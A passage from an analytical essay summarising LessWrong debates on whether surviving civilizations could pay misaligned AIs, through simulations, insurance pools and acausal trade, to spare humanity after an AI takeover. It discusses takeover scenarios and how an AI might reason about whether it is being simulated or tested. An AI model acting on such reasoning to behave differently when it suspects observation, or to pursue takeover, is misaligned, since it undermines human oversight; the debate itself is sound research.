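Soares expected N to be large, and explained why with a box of gas. Somebody compresses the gas into one part of the box, releases it, and leaves it for 13 billion years. An observer who measures its temperature and pressure can easily describe a plausible arrangement of the molecules. But it is almost impossible to describe one that would return to that part of the box if time ran backwards, as the real arrangement would. If the box holds one mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) that started in one half, only one plausible arrangement in 2^(6 × 10²³) would return there. Guessing how the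 gas was arranged ten minutes ago and simulating it from there hardly helps, so the observer would have to simulate it from the beginning.

Similarly, winners could invent any number of believable civilizations that destroyed themselves, but very few would match one that physics produced. Soares imagined that one branch in a billion resembles dath ilan, a fictional and much more competent version of Earth, and that nearly all such branches survive. Each could toss 30 quantum coins to choose one failed civilization in a billion, and spend a millionth of its resources on rescuing it. A millionth of the resources of one branch in a billion comes to one part in 10¹⁵ for each losing world, or ten million stars. (Soares wrote one part in 10¹⁸, which would still be thousands of stars.) But if the rescuers are also 50 bits short of knowing which civilizations are real, they could give each losing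 world less than a hundredth of a star, even by spending everything they own. He thought even a mature superintelligence might easily be 1,000 bits short.

Matolcsi answered that the AI would be just as ignorant. He imagined an AI that knows only that half of all civilizations succeed, and that each successful one runs two simulations of an AI takeover. There are two simulated AIs for every real one, so the AI should be two thirds confident that it is in a simulation. It then learns the strength of gravity on its planet, how many eyes its makers have, and that one of them is called Sam Altman. These details may be very unlikely, but they are equally unlikely in a real world and in a simulation, so its confidence should stay at two thirds.

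The LessWrong user dxu disagreed, using the example of a Solomonoff inductor, an ideal reasoner that favours explanations generated by short computer programs. A program that describes an AI in the real world has to specify the laws of physics and the AI's branch. A program that describes a simulated AI has to specify the same things for the simulators and also pick out the simulation. The second program is longer, so the inductor gives it less weight. Matolcsi replied that picking out a computer on a distant planet should take no more information than picking out the Earth. Soares agreed that this would be true if the simulators had only one simulation to choose from. Since they could run any of 2ᴺ, he thought identifying the right one would take N more bits.

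### The hundred-dollar bet

By then, Matolcsi had lost hope that either of them would persuade the other. He offered to bet $100 that judges they both trusted would side with him after reading the thread or a four-paragraph summary. Soares agreed in principle, provided they could settle on three judges and the terms. They were still working out the details in a private document when Soares changed his mind, so the bet never took place.

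He conceded two points. First, the simulators' uncertainty doesn't have to make their choice of AIs more scattered, in a relevant sense, than what physics itself produces, because the simulations are also physical events in branches that have real weight. Second, in the limit, the winners wouldn't have to invent anyone. They could watch for aliens evolving in their own territory, wait until the aliens were about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that AI as their sample. Such aliens may not exist, and the winners may be unable to hide from them without using a lot of resources, but he accepted that the argument only needs worlds where the aliens exist and hiding takes few resources.

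The second point applies even if the winners guess badly. An AI that finds a simulation convincing can't tell whether it is real or the winners made it up. By accepting the trade, it gives up a little if it is real and gains more if it is simulated. AIs that accept can therefore expect to control more resources on average, as long as they can't predict how the values of real and simulated AIs differ. Soares called his claim that simulators must concentrate on real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect".

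The concession did not change the 2⁻⁷⁵ figure, because p limits what the winners can spend even if they know exactly which AI to trade with. Soares also still thought the simulations were unnecessary, because winners who found an alien species' AI could introduce themselves. They could buy the species for one star and give the AI a second star as profit, which would have the same result as secretly testing the AI and giving it two stars for giving up one. Matolcsi still wanted some artificial simulations, to influence AIs that eventually discover there are no friendly aliens within reach.

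dxu thought Soares had conceded too much. The winners can imagine far more histories than they could ever simulate. If they choose from such a wide range, most of the simulations they do run should be noticeably different from anything physics produces. If an ideal reasoner in an ordinary physical world can work out that no simulator happened to choose that exact world, it would correctly conclude that it was real. But dxu acknowledged that this requires telling a perfect simulation from a very good one, which no reasoner with limited computing power could do.

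Soares agreed that fooling a superintelligence would be hard in practice, and that simulators who couldn't do it would have dramatically less buying power. But he considered the point moot because winners could still deal with real aliens. The objection is also weaker against Matolcsi's plan, in which a young AI has to bind itself before it is clever enough to investigate.

### Rival bids and buyers of stored minds

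Even if the winners have enough resources for a deal and know which AI to offer it to, someone else may offer that AI more. Soares imagined an AI in another losing branch whose goal is to make staples. It might turn its last two planets into paperclips if a paperclip maximizer turns one last planet into staples. The staple-making AI's branch might also have more weight than the one where humans survived.

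Matolcsi expected few AIs to want the Earth as much as humans do. The staple maximizer would presumably accept any planet, so the paperclip maximizer could give it a different one and still sell the Earth to humans. But if every planet has a buyer, the paperclip maximizer loses a sale by sparing the Earth. If the going rate is two planets of paperclips for one of staples, and the branches have equal weight, humans would need to offer more than two planets of paperclips, and Matolcsi's ten would still be enough. The winners would be much worse off if rivals were also bidding for the first year of the AI's expansion, when sparing humans takes the most resources.

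Another commenter worried about competing offers from civilizations descended from other animals. For example, the Triassic relatives of crocodiles might have had a 20 percent chance of eventually producing a civilization that aligned its AI, while humans who align theirs end up with only 0.01 percent of worlds. The crocodiles' relatives would then have 2,000 times as many resources to offer, and a misaligned AI might try to find out what they wanted before it considered humans. Matolcsi doubted that such civilizations would care much about their less intelligent relatives. Their offers would harm humans only if they wanted something incompatible with human survival, or if they increased how much humans had to offer for anything the AI could provide.

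Soares suggested in 2022 that brain scans might be sold to aliens, and by 2024 he expected such sales to matter more than payments from winning branches. Some aliens might buy the scans to give people a pleasant life, as he hoped humans would do for others. But he thought that humans who promise to do this are usually moved by kindness, since they don't first ask whether the aliens would have done the same for them. If other buyers also act on their own values rather than under a bargain, what they do with human minds will depend on those values. He therefore expected the result to be weird rather than nice, though after his discussion with Matolcsi he accepted that the share of aliens acting under a bargain is "not vanishingly small".

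Greenblatt pointed out that copying a scan takes essentially no resources, so buyers don't have to outbid each other. The AI could give one copy of a human mind to aliens who wanted it for a strange ritual and another to aliens who wanted to treat it well. He guessed that running the scans in a reasonable way would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe, which is less than a thousandth of a star. People might still object to the rituals, even if other copies of them were living happily elsewhere. If the buyers want only scans, the AI has a reason to record people's brains but no reason to leave those people alive afterwards.

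## Whether civilizations can insure each other before they know their own competence

If alignment is so hard that almost every human branch fails, the few humans who succeed will have too few resources to rescue the rest, and any help would have to come from other species. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt supposed that evolved life might control about 1 percent of the multiverse and spend a millionth of its resources on saving aliens from their AIs, which would come to one part in 100 million overall. Soares saw no reason in decision theory for a competent species to spend resources on rescuing especially foolish ones. Greenblatt partly conceded this, because the argument for rescue is clearest when people rescue versions of themselves. But he thought it could be extended through an insurance pool, in which species agree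 to rescue each other before any knows whether it will need rescuing.

Each civilization joins the insurance pool without a signed agreement, by asking what policy it would have chosen before it learned about the dangers of AI, when it couldn't tell how competent it would turn out to be. If it succeeds in aligning its AI, it uses some of its resources to save civilizations that failed, but only those that would have done the same if they had succeeded.

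### Three planets

Greenblatt's example has three planets with evolved life, all of equal weight, and nothing else. The inhabitants of each would give up to a thousandth of all their future resources to avoid dying. Each planet independently has a 50 percent chance of an AI takeover, and everyone knows this. The planets are in the same universe, so winners can eventually trade directly with the other civilizations.

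A planet on its own has a 1 in 2 chance of dying. In the pool, its people die only if all three planets fail, which has a ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 8, chance of happening. The pool raises each planet's chance of survival from 50 percent to 87.5 percent, and a pool of ten such planets would raise it to 99.9 percent.

The winner gives up little even when it has to rescue both of the others. If each AI wants one part in 100 million of the winner's resources, the winner gives up two parts in 100 million, a fifty-thousandth of what it was willing to give. As with insurance between human branches, the expected share of resources hardly changes.

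All of this depends on the planets failing independently. Suppose instead that, with probability r, a single shared fact such as the difficulty of alignment decides the fate of every planet at once, and that otherwise the planets succeed or fail separately. For n planets, the chance that all of them fail is

r/2 + (1 − r)/2ⁿ.

| Chance that one shared fact decides everything (r) | All fail, three planets | All fail, ten planets | All fail, a very large pool |
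|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 31.3% | 25.0% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 46.3% | 45.0% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Adding members can't bring the risk below r/2. If r is 1, the pool is useless, because whenever one planet needs rescuing, all of them do.

### The smoker with a tumour

Soares agreed that the three planets would make the deal if they had no other options, but he expected trouble once the more competent ones thought a little further and worked out which planets were really in danger. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat who wants to join an insurance pool against cancer. People may donate towards his medical bills, but they won't insure him. He might argue that they would all have wanted to join before anyone had felt their own throat for a tumour, but the others would answer that they don't smoke. Smoking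 stands for a civilization's incompetence, and the tumour for its approaching death by AI.

Greenblatt replied that the man would have wanted to join at age ten, before he started smoking. He imagined a society of selfish people who each have a one in ten chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. At age ten, they can promise to give up a millionth of that fortune in return for excellent health insurance if they stay poor. If a galaxy has 10¹¹ stars, their promises would provide about 11,000 stars for each poor person. Greenblatt thought people don't insure their whole incomes this way because of irrationality, legal obstacles and adverse selection, in which those who expect to do well stay out of the pool.

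Soares had described something close to adverse selection. In another of Greenblatt's examples, every planet currently puts its risk of takeover at 50 percent, but with more thought could learn that its risk is either 99.99999 percent or 0.0000001 percent. By the earlier formula for the premium, a planet with even odds can buy a payout of one part in 100 million for a premium of the same size. A planet that has learned it is in the high-risk group would have to offer about a tenth of everything it might own for the same payout, while a planet in the low-risk group would have almost no reason to buy insurance. Everyone does better by making the deal before thinking, and Greenblatt argued that an updateless agent gets the same result by honouring that deal afterwards.

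He also thought that a civilization with an 80 or 90 percent risk could still join at a higher rate. At a fair rate, the premium for a civilization with a 15 percent chance of survival would be about 560 times the premium for one with a 99 percent chance. Varying the rate accounts for differences in risk that members can see when they join, but it doesn't help a civilization whose chances, once known, are practically zero. The argument therefore depends on whether members may ignore what they could find out.

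### Ignoring a fact that anyone could work out

Greenblatt compared the pool to a counterfactual mugging that depends on whether the 20th digit of pi is odd. Omega doesn't know the digit when it makes the deal, but the player could look it up. An updateless agent can consider both outcomes of a coin toss because the coin might have landed either way, but the 20th digit after the decimal point is 6 and couldn't have been anything else. To treat the digit like a coin toss, an agent has to be logically updateless, which means choosing its policy from a state of knowledge in which it hasn't yet done the calculation.

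Soares said that nobody has a great account of how it should work. The agent must know enough mathematics to understand the offer but not enough to know the digit, and the theory doesn't specify how much it should know within that range. The agent also has to consider what would follow if the digit were odd, the kind of impossible supposition that Schwarz found troubling in functional decision theory.

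The difficulty of alignment is at least partly a logical fact. Apart from quantum chance, a powerful enough reasoner could calculate what kind of AI people will build from the laws of physics and the state of the world today. Members of the pool have to choose as if they hadn't done that calculation.

Soares rejects the idea that LDT is about keeping commitments made in ignorance, though he doesn't object to rescuing people in lost worlds. He illustrates this with Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver will take a stranded person out of the desert only if he predicts that they will pay him in town. Soares would pay at the cash machine because, when he imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. Similarly, he expects that some competent civilizations will look for places where their own history could have gone wrong and pay the AIs there. They would prefer a multiverse where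 everyone lives and the survivors are slightly poorer to one where people in the unlucky branches die. Greenblatt agreed with this account and said he talked about commitments only because that framing is easier to follow. The two still disagreed about whether civilizations would do the same for strangers.

Soares pictured the predictor in the pi problem as paying the player to make a decision that doesn't depend on the digit. The player may know the digit but can't act on it. Soares proposed that an offer like this is worth accepting if it pays more than the value of the information the player agrees not to use.

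The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do with it than without it. With Nesov's stakes, Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and gives $10,000 if the digit is even and it predicts that the player would have paid. A careless predictor might check only what the player would say when asked for the money, not how the player decided. The player could then calculate the digit before answering. If it is odd, the request is real and the player refuses. If it is even, the request can exist only in the predictor's model of the player, so the player loses nothing by agreeing to pay. This trick is worth ½ × $10,000 = $5,000 on average, while always paying is worth $4,950, so the information is worth $50. A careful predictor won't reward anyone who uses the trick. It effectively offers $5,000 on average for giving up information worth $50, and the player should accept.

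Soares thought a late digit of pi would usually pass this test, as long as the player could tell that nobody had picked the digit to cheat them. He thought ignorance of one's own competence would fail it, because a civilization's competence is closely connected to how it reasons about everything else. In his view, the pool offers insurance only if members decide without relying on how competent they are and without reasoning about the offer with any particular skill. He compared this to a contract that is "void if you try to read the fine print", and thought competent civilizations would rightly suspect someone of trying to cheat them.

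The damage depends on how much a member has to ignore. Suppose a civilization has even odds of being one of the safe ones, only has to ignore whether it is, and the premium is a millionth of its resources. Using that information would save it the premium half the time, so the information is worth half a millionth of its resources. In exchange for ignoring it, the civilization gets a good chance of rescue in the half of cases where it would otherwise die, which easily passes Soares's test. But if it also has to give up careful thinking about what else it could do with those resources, it may lose far more.

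Soares thought a competent civilization could put its resources to better use. It might contain a small group of rogues who could start an uprising and launch an AI too early. The civilization could probably work out exactly what that AI would want, and insure itself against that danger before it considered strangers. It could also look for partners who can see it and base their decisions on its decisions, which humans today can't do. Or it could leave the misaligned AI out and recreate a dead civilization in a simulation. Soares doubted that choosing which civilization to recreate was much harder than working out what to offer the AI that killed it, and a simulation would avoid giving that AI a share of the resources.

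He had a further worry about these rescue simulations. If people feel that being recreated somewhere far away doesn't really count, the AI may not put much value on a payment that arrives far away either. An AI that learns its humans have insurance might toss quantum coins and spare them in only a tiny fraction of branches. This objection is weaker for an AI that values paperclips equally wherever they are.

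Matolcsi's version of the pool, in which winners in large universes also rescue civilizations in smaller ones, has a similar problem. Once civilizations work out the range of sizes, those in the largest universe know that no one in a larger one can rescue them in return. He hoped the agreement would hold because they had in effect made it before they knew this. Greenblatt doubted that this version would work exactly as described, since rescuing a place with more measure would take more resources.

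Updatelessness also doesn't determine whose state of ignorance the members of an insurance pool should reason from. In a separate discussion of threats, JamesFaville, a LessWrong user who works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, pointed out that a threatener and its target can each try to fix a policy without regard to the other's, and that updatelessness alone doesn't settle which of them succeeds. Members of a pool could compete over terms in a similar way. A species that looked safe from early on would want everyone to reason from a point when this was already clear, because its fair premium would then be lower, while a species that looked doomed would want everyone to reason from an earlier point.

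### The future AI as the party to the deal

JamesFaville replied to Soares's point about skill that the party to the deal would be the aligned AI that humans build in worlds where they succeed. Humans today can't make their decisions depend on those of aliens, and can't rescue anyone. Even if Soares is right that a civilization's competence is closely connected with how its members reason, a superintelligent AI can reason well whether its makers were wise or merely lucky. It could therefore set aside facts about their competence without having to reason badly about anything else.

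The reply distinguishes physical facts, such as how atoms are arranged on Earth at a given date, from logical facts, which determine what sort of AI a civilization with that arrangement will build. Neither kind is much use for predicting success without the other. JamesFaville imagined traders that take account of all the physical facts up to some cut-off, perhaps late enough to include people now alive, but ignore some of the logical facts needed to interpret them. An alien AI could then know every physical fact about the Earth of 2024 and still treat Earth's success at alignment as uncertain, much as someone can know the definition of pi without knowing its 20th digit.

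What humans can offer depends heavily on which facts the traders ignore. Greenblatt understood Soares to put the risk of takeover at about 85 percent, which leaves a 15 percent chance of success. If the AI gives the worlds where humans succeed a weight of 15 percent, humans in those worlds can secure a payout of one part in 100 million of resources for a premium of about six parts in 100 million. If it gives those worlds a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, even all their resources would not cover the premium for that payout. JamesFaville argued that a weight closer to 15 percent is the relevant kind for plausible trading partners.

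One objection is that the AI in a losing world would be trading with an aligned AI that doesn't exist there and may exist almost nowhere. JamesFaville accepted that someone who buys insurance for safety has good reason to prefer partners who exist. But a misaligned AI with linear or increasing returns isn't looking for safety, and may accept a risky deal if the average terms are good. Humans who badly want to survive could offer it very good terms. The AI could also use its expected profit in further trades with others who accept such promises, so the deal wouldn't necessarily compete with other uses of its resources.

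JamesFaville also listed ways this could fail. The AI might have a better opportunity that it must take immediately or that requires everything it owns. Partners like our aligned AI might be too hard for it to find, or it might strongly dislike what it would have to do for humans. The aligned AI might put so many restrictions on the use of the resources it gives its partner that they lose most of their value. Misaligned AIs from Earth might not adopt UDT.

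The reply removes the requirement that members reason badly, which was the most damaging part of Soares's test. But it doesn't explain why all the traders would ignore the same logical facts. An AI that had worked out how hard alignment was before it adopted UDT might see no reason to go back to an earlier state of ignorance.

JamesFaville guessed that humanity had a 30 percent chance of surviving misalignment "to a substantial extent" through some kind of insurance trade. This estimate assumes humanity doesn't survive to that extent in some easier way, such as the AI caring slightly about people. JamesFaville gave another 15 percent to something like evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which agents cooperate because they treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, and 10 percent to other related schemes. These are rough personal guesses, not calculations.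 JamesFaville didn't think working out insurance schemes was very important or urgent, though understanding the wider dynamics of acausal bargaining might be.

### How many members would survive

In his last reply to Soares, Greenblatt proposed a pool made up only of civilizations that look about as competent to Soares as ours does, so that nobody would need to persuade more competent species to join. If Soares gives each of these civilizations an 85 percent risk of takeover, he should also think it very unlikely that more than 99.9 percent of them fail. Greenblatt expected more than 0.1 percent to survive even in the worst tenth of the cases where our own world loses. He conceded that defining a pool by one person's sense of competence would be arbitrary, but did so for the sake of argument. He himself put the risk of takeover at only 35 percent, and guessed without much thought that 30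 percent of similar civilizations would survive in the worst tenth of cases.

If 0.1 percent of civilizations survive, each survivor has to rescue 999 others. If each rescue takes one part in 100 million of the survivor's resources, the total is about a hundred-thousandth, well within the thousandth that Greenblatt's aliens would give. A thousandth would be enough until only about one civilization in 100,000 survived. The pool can therefore still work when failures are very strongly correlated, as long as a few members escape.

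Soares restated the proposal assuming that each civilization gives a millionth of its resources if it wins, that one in a thousand wins, and that distance, the AIs' fees and rival offers cut the payout by a factor of 1,000. Each losing world then receives 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one part in a trillion. By Greenblatt's later estimates, that would be about enough to get an AI to keep people as scanned minds, but probably too little to get it to keep the Earth habitable. If winners gave a thousandth of their resources instead, each losing world would receive one part in a billion, which might be enough for both.

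Soares mainly doubted that anything like one in a thousand civilizations in a pool of species resembling us would solve alignment. He saw a decent chance that their failures are "hypercorrelated". Much of his expectation of doom comes from worlds where a civilization like the fictional dath ilan could solve alignment but Earth isn't close. In those worlds, the pool would contain almost no civilizations able to insure the others, and would be little better than a pool of branches of human history that split within about the last 12,000 years.

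The disagreement is therefore about how the 85 percent divides between worlds where practically every similar civilization fails and worlds where at least one in 100,000 succeeds. If the split were 60 points to 25, for example, a perfectly reliable pool would reduce the risk of extinction from 85 percent to 60 percent. If Greenblatt is right, insurance could cover nearly all of the 85 points. Neither of them offered evidence about the split beyond their general views of how hard alignment is.

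Soares also worried that alien rescuers might treat humans in strange and dangerous ways, such as giving each person freedom and a budget for granting wishes, which many people might not survive. He still expected sales of brain scans, or rescues by civilizations that simply cared, to matter more than payments from the pool.

### Choosing strategies at random

If civilizations would all fail by following the same bad plan, they could make their failures less correlated by following different plans. In May 2025, a LessWrong user proposed that each civilization choose its approach to AI partly at random, so that at least a few survive to rescue the others. For example, people could agree on a date to generate a random number. If it fell in the top 5 percent, they would follow MIRI's very pessimistic strategy with less argument and more urgency, and some would leave their jobs at AI companies.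 Anyone reluctant could insist on the top 1 percent. The proposal extends pi-rogers's suggestion of using a quantum random number generator, which concerned the branches of one civilization, to many civilizations.

To see what the members gain and lose, suppose that exactly one of two plans works, that the same plan works for everyone, and that plan A has a 70 percent chance of working.

| Civilizations that try plan B | Survivors if A works | Survivors if B works | Average survivors before any rescue |
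|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | None | 70% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 69.96% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| Half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If every civilization follows plan A, there is a 30 percent chance that none survives to rescue the others. If one in a thousand tries plan B, some survive whether or not plan A works, and the earlier figures suggest that they would have enough resources to rescue the rest. This lowers the average share of resources in friendly hands by only 0.04 percentage points. According to the proposal, a total utilitarian might still object, because randomizing reduces the expected number of happy lives. Someone who mainly wants people now alive to survive would probably accept the loss.

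Randomizing doesn't help if none of the available plans would work, which is close to what Soares fears. It also requires a civilization to follow the plan it draws, even when most of its people think another is better. One commenter doubted that a random strategy was a coherent idea for a civilization, since it is a collection of individuals without a decision theory of its own. The post had pointed out that history is already random. If accidents of history lead similar civilizations to try very different approaches, the pool has some of this variety without deliberate randomizing, and Greenblatt's 0.1 percent becomes more plausible.

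Earlier, *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox* had connected randomizing with the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien civilizations. A commenter there doubted that randomness was the whole answer, and gave the example of a student who has to guess which fruit an examiner is thinking of, and who knows that an equally clever student has already tried and failed. The earlier student probably said "apple", so the second should avoid "apple" instead of choosing at random. If N students have failed, the next should avoid the N most likely answers. This advice suits a civilization with evidence that others like it have already tried the obvious plan and died. Members of an insurance pool have to choose without seeing each other's results, so most of them should still follow the plan they think best.

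## Whether the winners would pay once they had won

Nesov's coin game stipulates that Omega will pay, but we can't simply assume that victorious humans would hand over planets. When the time came to do so, they would already have what they wanted and know that their own world was safe. If a misaligned AI predicts that humans would keep everything, it has no reason to spare anyone.

### A promise to a later self

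Matolcsi expected to be tempted not to pay. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he wrote that he was afraid of an AI killing everyone he loved, so giving up a small fraction of the universe to prevent this seemed an obviously good deal. But if humanity won, he and his friends would have survived, and perhaps a million years later, giving up ten planets to save one Earth somewhere else might look like a waste. He worried that he would then think it over in safety and decide he was a total utilitarian after all, so he wanted to commit himself in advance.

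The LessWrong user Buck advised Matolcsi to promise only that he would think carefully about the argument after superintelligence arrived, and carry out the scheme if it still seemed good. Buck thought acausal trade might be too dangerous for stronger promises. Matolcsi agreed that he shouldn't make a blanket commitment before anyone knew how to handle blackmail. For instance, if a civilization always honoured promises its ancestors made out of fear, others might profit by frightening the ancestors.

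Dai, in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, doubted that people today could commit themselves, because nothing they do now would bind their later selves. He compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich, a vow he would ignore as an adult. Ben Pace, another participant, had known a few adults who made such commitments to themselves, but thought they were unusual. Matolcsi replied that a child who solemnly promised one hundred-millionth of his future money, or ten cents out of $10 million, would usually keep his word.

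Dai wasn't persuaded. People might keep such a promise because they thought they owed something to their former selves, but he didn't expect future people to think so. The fraction would also matter more to them if their returns to resources didn't diminish. Someone who owned a dozen galaxies and valued every star equally would be giving up about 12,000 stars.

Matolcsi eventually made a softer promise. If humanity wins and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know the outcome. Unless some currently unknown objection turns up, he will argue for the scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant fraction of his own resources on it. He invited others to post similar promises. The exception makes the promise safer to make, but it leaves the decision to his later self, whose reasoning he distrusted.

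Another commenter, avturchin, thought the uncertainty might not matter, because a young AI wouldn't know what the winners would do either. It would put the chance of payment at one half and still take the deal. The earlier condition for a paperclip maximizer makes it possible to check this. If c is the chance that the winners pay, the AI should spare the Earth when

p × R × c > 1 − p,

where p is the weight of the winning worlds and R is the number of planets on offer for one Earth.

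| Weight of winning worlds (p) | Lowest chance of payment if the offer is 10 planets | Lowest chance of payment if the offer is 100 planets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% |
| 0.05 | The offer is too small | 19% |

If the chance of payment is one half, ten planets are enough when p is 0.2 but not when it is 0.1. Winners who intend to pay can make up for those who don't by offering more. But avturchin gave no reason for choosing one half, and an AI that knew how rarely people keep promises to their younger selves might choose a much lower figure.

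### Caring only about the real world

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, agreed with Dai about promises but asked how that view fit with Dai's support for UDT, which also has people act as an earlier self would have chosen. Dai answered that if his future self follows something like UDT, he will do so because he thinks it is right, not because of any commitment.

DiGiovanni said that he intrinsically cares only about the real world. Once Nesov's coin lands tails, the world where it landed heads doesn't exist, so he sees no reason to pay $100 for its sake. He thinks people usually justify paying by appealing to consistency over time, the idea that a rational person's choices should fit together into a plan that the person would have endorsed at the start.

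Parfit's hitchhiker shows why this idea is attractive. In this thought experiment, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him $100 once they reach town. If she knows that she will refuse once she is safe, she would gladly spend another $20 on a device that punished her for refusing, for a total of $120. A traveller who can be relied on to pay spends only $100. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined using a bomb that would blow off his arm if he refused to pay, and asked why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay.

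DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, answers that the traveller in the desert and the traveller in town are two different decision-makers. He takes this view from the philosopher Brian Hedden, who calls it time-slice rationality. The two share most of their values but have different evidence, and neither has to act on what the other knew. If their choices add up to a loss, they have failed to coordinate, but neither has been irrational. DiGiovanni compares the later traveller to her mother, who values her survival just as much. If the mother met them in town and the driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demanded that she burn $5, the mother would see no point in doing so.

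The comparison shifts the intuition but doesn't settle the question. Someone who thinks the later traveller should pay may think the mother should too, if the driver had rescued her daughter only because he predicted that the mother would pay.

Dai found it puzzling that someone who cares only about the one real world would want to overrule his later self, who knows more about which world that is. This would make sense if the person's values kept changing so that he cared only about the worlds he might still be in, but Dai thought that a strange way to be altruistic. DiGiovanni replied that the two selves have different incentives. Before the rescue, the traveller gains if the driver expects her to pay, but once she is at the cash machine, she gains by keeping the money.

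DiGiovanni accepts that people should bind their later selves when they can, and that it might even be useful to convince oneself that updatelessness is rational. But he argues that an intention is not a binding commitment. Habit helps someone who means to go to the gym, and conscience helps someone who means to keep a secret, but nothing similar helps a person give up a large sum for no visible benefit. He worries that people make "fake commitments", in which they gain nothing at first, because a good predictor could see that they were free to change their minds, and still give something up later. Matolcsi's promise may be a fake commitment in this sense.

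*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* takes a more hopeful view. It proposes a "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have bound oneself to do. People already do this in small ways, such as getting up early because they decided to the night before. The essay describes the motive as loyalty to one's past self. In its hardest example, Omega has put a bomb in one box if it predicted that you would take the other, which is full of glitter that would take hours to clean up. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion times, and you can see the bomb. If you had judged beforehand that avoiding the cleaning was worth such a tiny risk of death, the commitment would now require you to take the box with the bomb. The essay calls it an empirical question whether anyone could do this.

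The winners would find it much easier to keep their promise than the traveller who reaches town the same day, since they would lose only some spare planets. But they would have to keep it for far longer, and many of those deciding whether to keep it might not have made the promise themselves. Hedden's picture of separate decision-makers therefore fits the winners better than it fits the traveller.

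Academic opinion seems to favor DiGiovanni's position, at least on a related question. In *Dynamic rationality* (2025), Schwarz reports that most philosophers don't seem to believe in rules of rationality that directly connect past beliefs with present ones. They think people should fit their beliefs to their present evidence. This view is about beliefs, though, and a philosopher could hold it and still think that people should stick to their plans.

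How much this dispute matters to the winners depends on whether the losing worlds are real. If they exist as other branches, someone who cares only about what is real can still care about the people there, and may pay because AIs spare those people in return for such payments. If the losing worlds were merely possible, payment would rescue nobody who exists. The winners might also discover that alignment was easy and that hardly any branch failed. They would then be paying for the sake of worlds that could never have existed, which requires the logical updatelessness that Greenblatt's insurance pool relies on.

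Greenblatt thought that promising in advance mattered only to people who care notably less about other universes than about their own and who use evidential decision theory. Anyone who cares about both equally can hand over resources after winning, without a promise. Evidential reasoners treat their own promise as a sign that others like them are promising too. Causal reasoners wouldn't care about that sign, and updateless ones would hand over resources without having promised.

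### Dai's doubts about his own theory

In the same exchange, Dai said that he no longer fully endorsed UDT. He still thought it better than any other specific approach he knew, but he wasn't confident that it would never be replaced. He was especially opposed to building it into AIs, because if UDT implies that its followers should keep using it, the AIs might never give it up.

He had listed his reasons in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, which describes seven open problems:

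1. Humans seem to have indexical values, which depend on who or where one is. People with such values would want to change how their later selves choose. UDT assumes that an agent has no such values.
2. Agents may race to commit themselves first by reasoning less, and nobody knows how to make the obvious form of logical updatelessness work.
3. UDT treats different ways of reasoning about one's place among possible observers as different preferences. It is unclear whether this is right, or where the preferences would come from.
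4. In some populations, a few causal reasoners do better than the updateless majority.
5. Game theory is generally more confusing for updateless agents than for causal ones.
6. UDT assumes that agents can read their own source code, which humans can't do, so it is unclear how humans should judge whether their choices are correlated with anyone else's.
7. Nobody has settled how to define what would follow if a decision procedure gave a different answer.

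The first and sixth apply directly to the winners. If they care most about their own world, UDT doesn't describe their values, and if they can't tell how closely their choice is tied to an AI's, they can't tell what their payment achieves.

The fourth suggests how a civilization could cheat. Suppose 90 percent of prisoners are updateless and stay silent, 10 percent are causal reasoners and confess, and nobody can tell them apart. With the sentences in Schwarz's example, an updateless prisoner serves 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years on average, and a causal one serves 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years. Similarly, if AIs spared humans because most civilizations paid, a civilization that never paid would be rescued when it lost and keep everything when it won. This would not work if the AIs could predict each civilization separately.

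### Who would want to pay

Depending on their values, some winners might want to save people even if no promise or theory of rationality required it. For a total utilitarian, the deal is a net loss of nine planets, but someone who wants the particular people on the rescued Earth to live may think saving them is worth far more than ten planets, as Matolcsi does.

Matolcsi has some sympathy with both views. He says he has a moral parliament, an imaginary assembly in which each moral outlook holds seats in proportion to the weight he gives it. The utilitarian members vote against the deal, and those who don't want his friends and their children killed vote for it. If each group controlled resources in proportion to its seats, a group with only 1 percent of the seats could spend a million times as much as one part in 100 million of the total.

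One commenter argued that no consistent set of values would lead someone to make this deal. People who want at least one Earth society to continue already have that in the worlds where humans win, the commenter said, while those who want as many Earths as possible should create more of them and have no reason to ask for only a billion years each. Matolcsi thought the commenter was probably right and said such arguments had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism. But he expected every moral theory to turn out somewhat incoherent, and the common-sense members of his moral parliament still held far more than one seat in 100 million.

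The winners also don't all have to agree to pay. If the universe were divided equally, as Matolcsi supposes, 80 people would together own one part in 100 million of it, which is 1,000 galaxies, or about a dozen each. He acknowledged that more people would be needed if the chance of alignment was below one half, and also to leave the AI a profit. His division and the earlier formula for the premium together give the number needed before any profit.

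| Weight of winning worlds (p) | Premium for a payout of 1 in 100 million | Donors needed if each gives everything | Donors needed if each gives 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 8,000 |
| 0.2 | 4 in 100 million | 320 | 32,000 |
| 0.1 | 9 in 100 million | 720 | 72,000 |
| 0.001 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 80,000 | About 8 million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 100 | About 80 million | Everyone |

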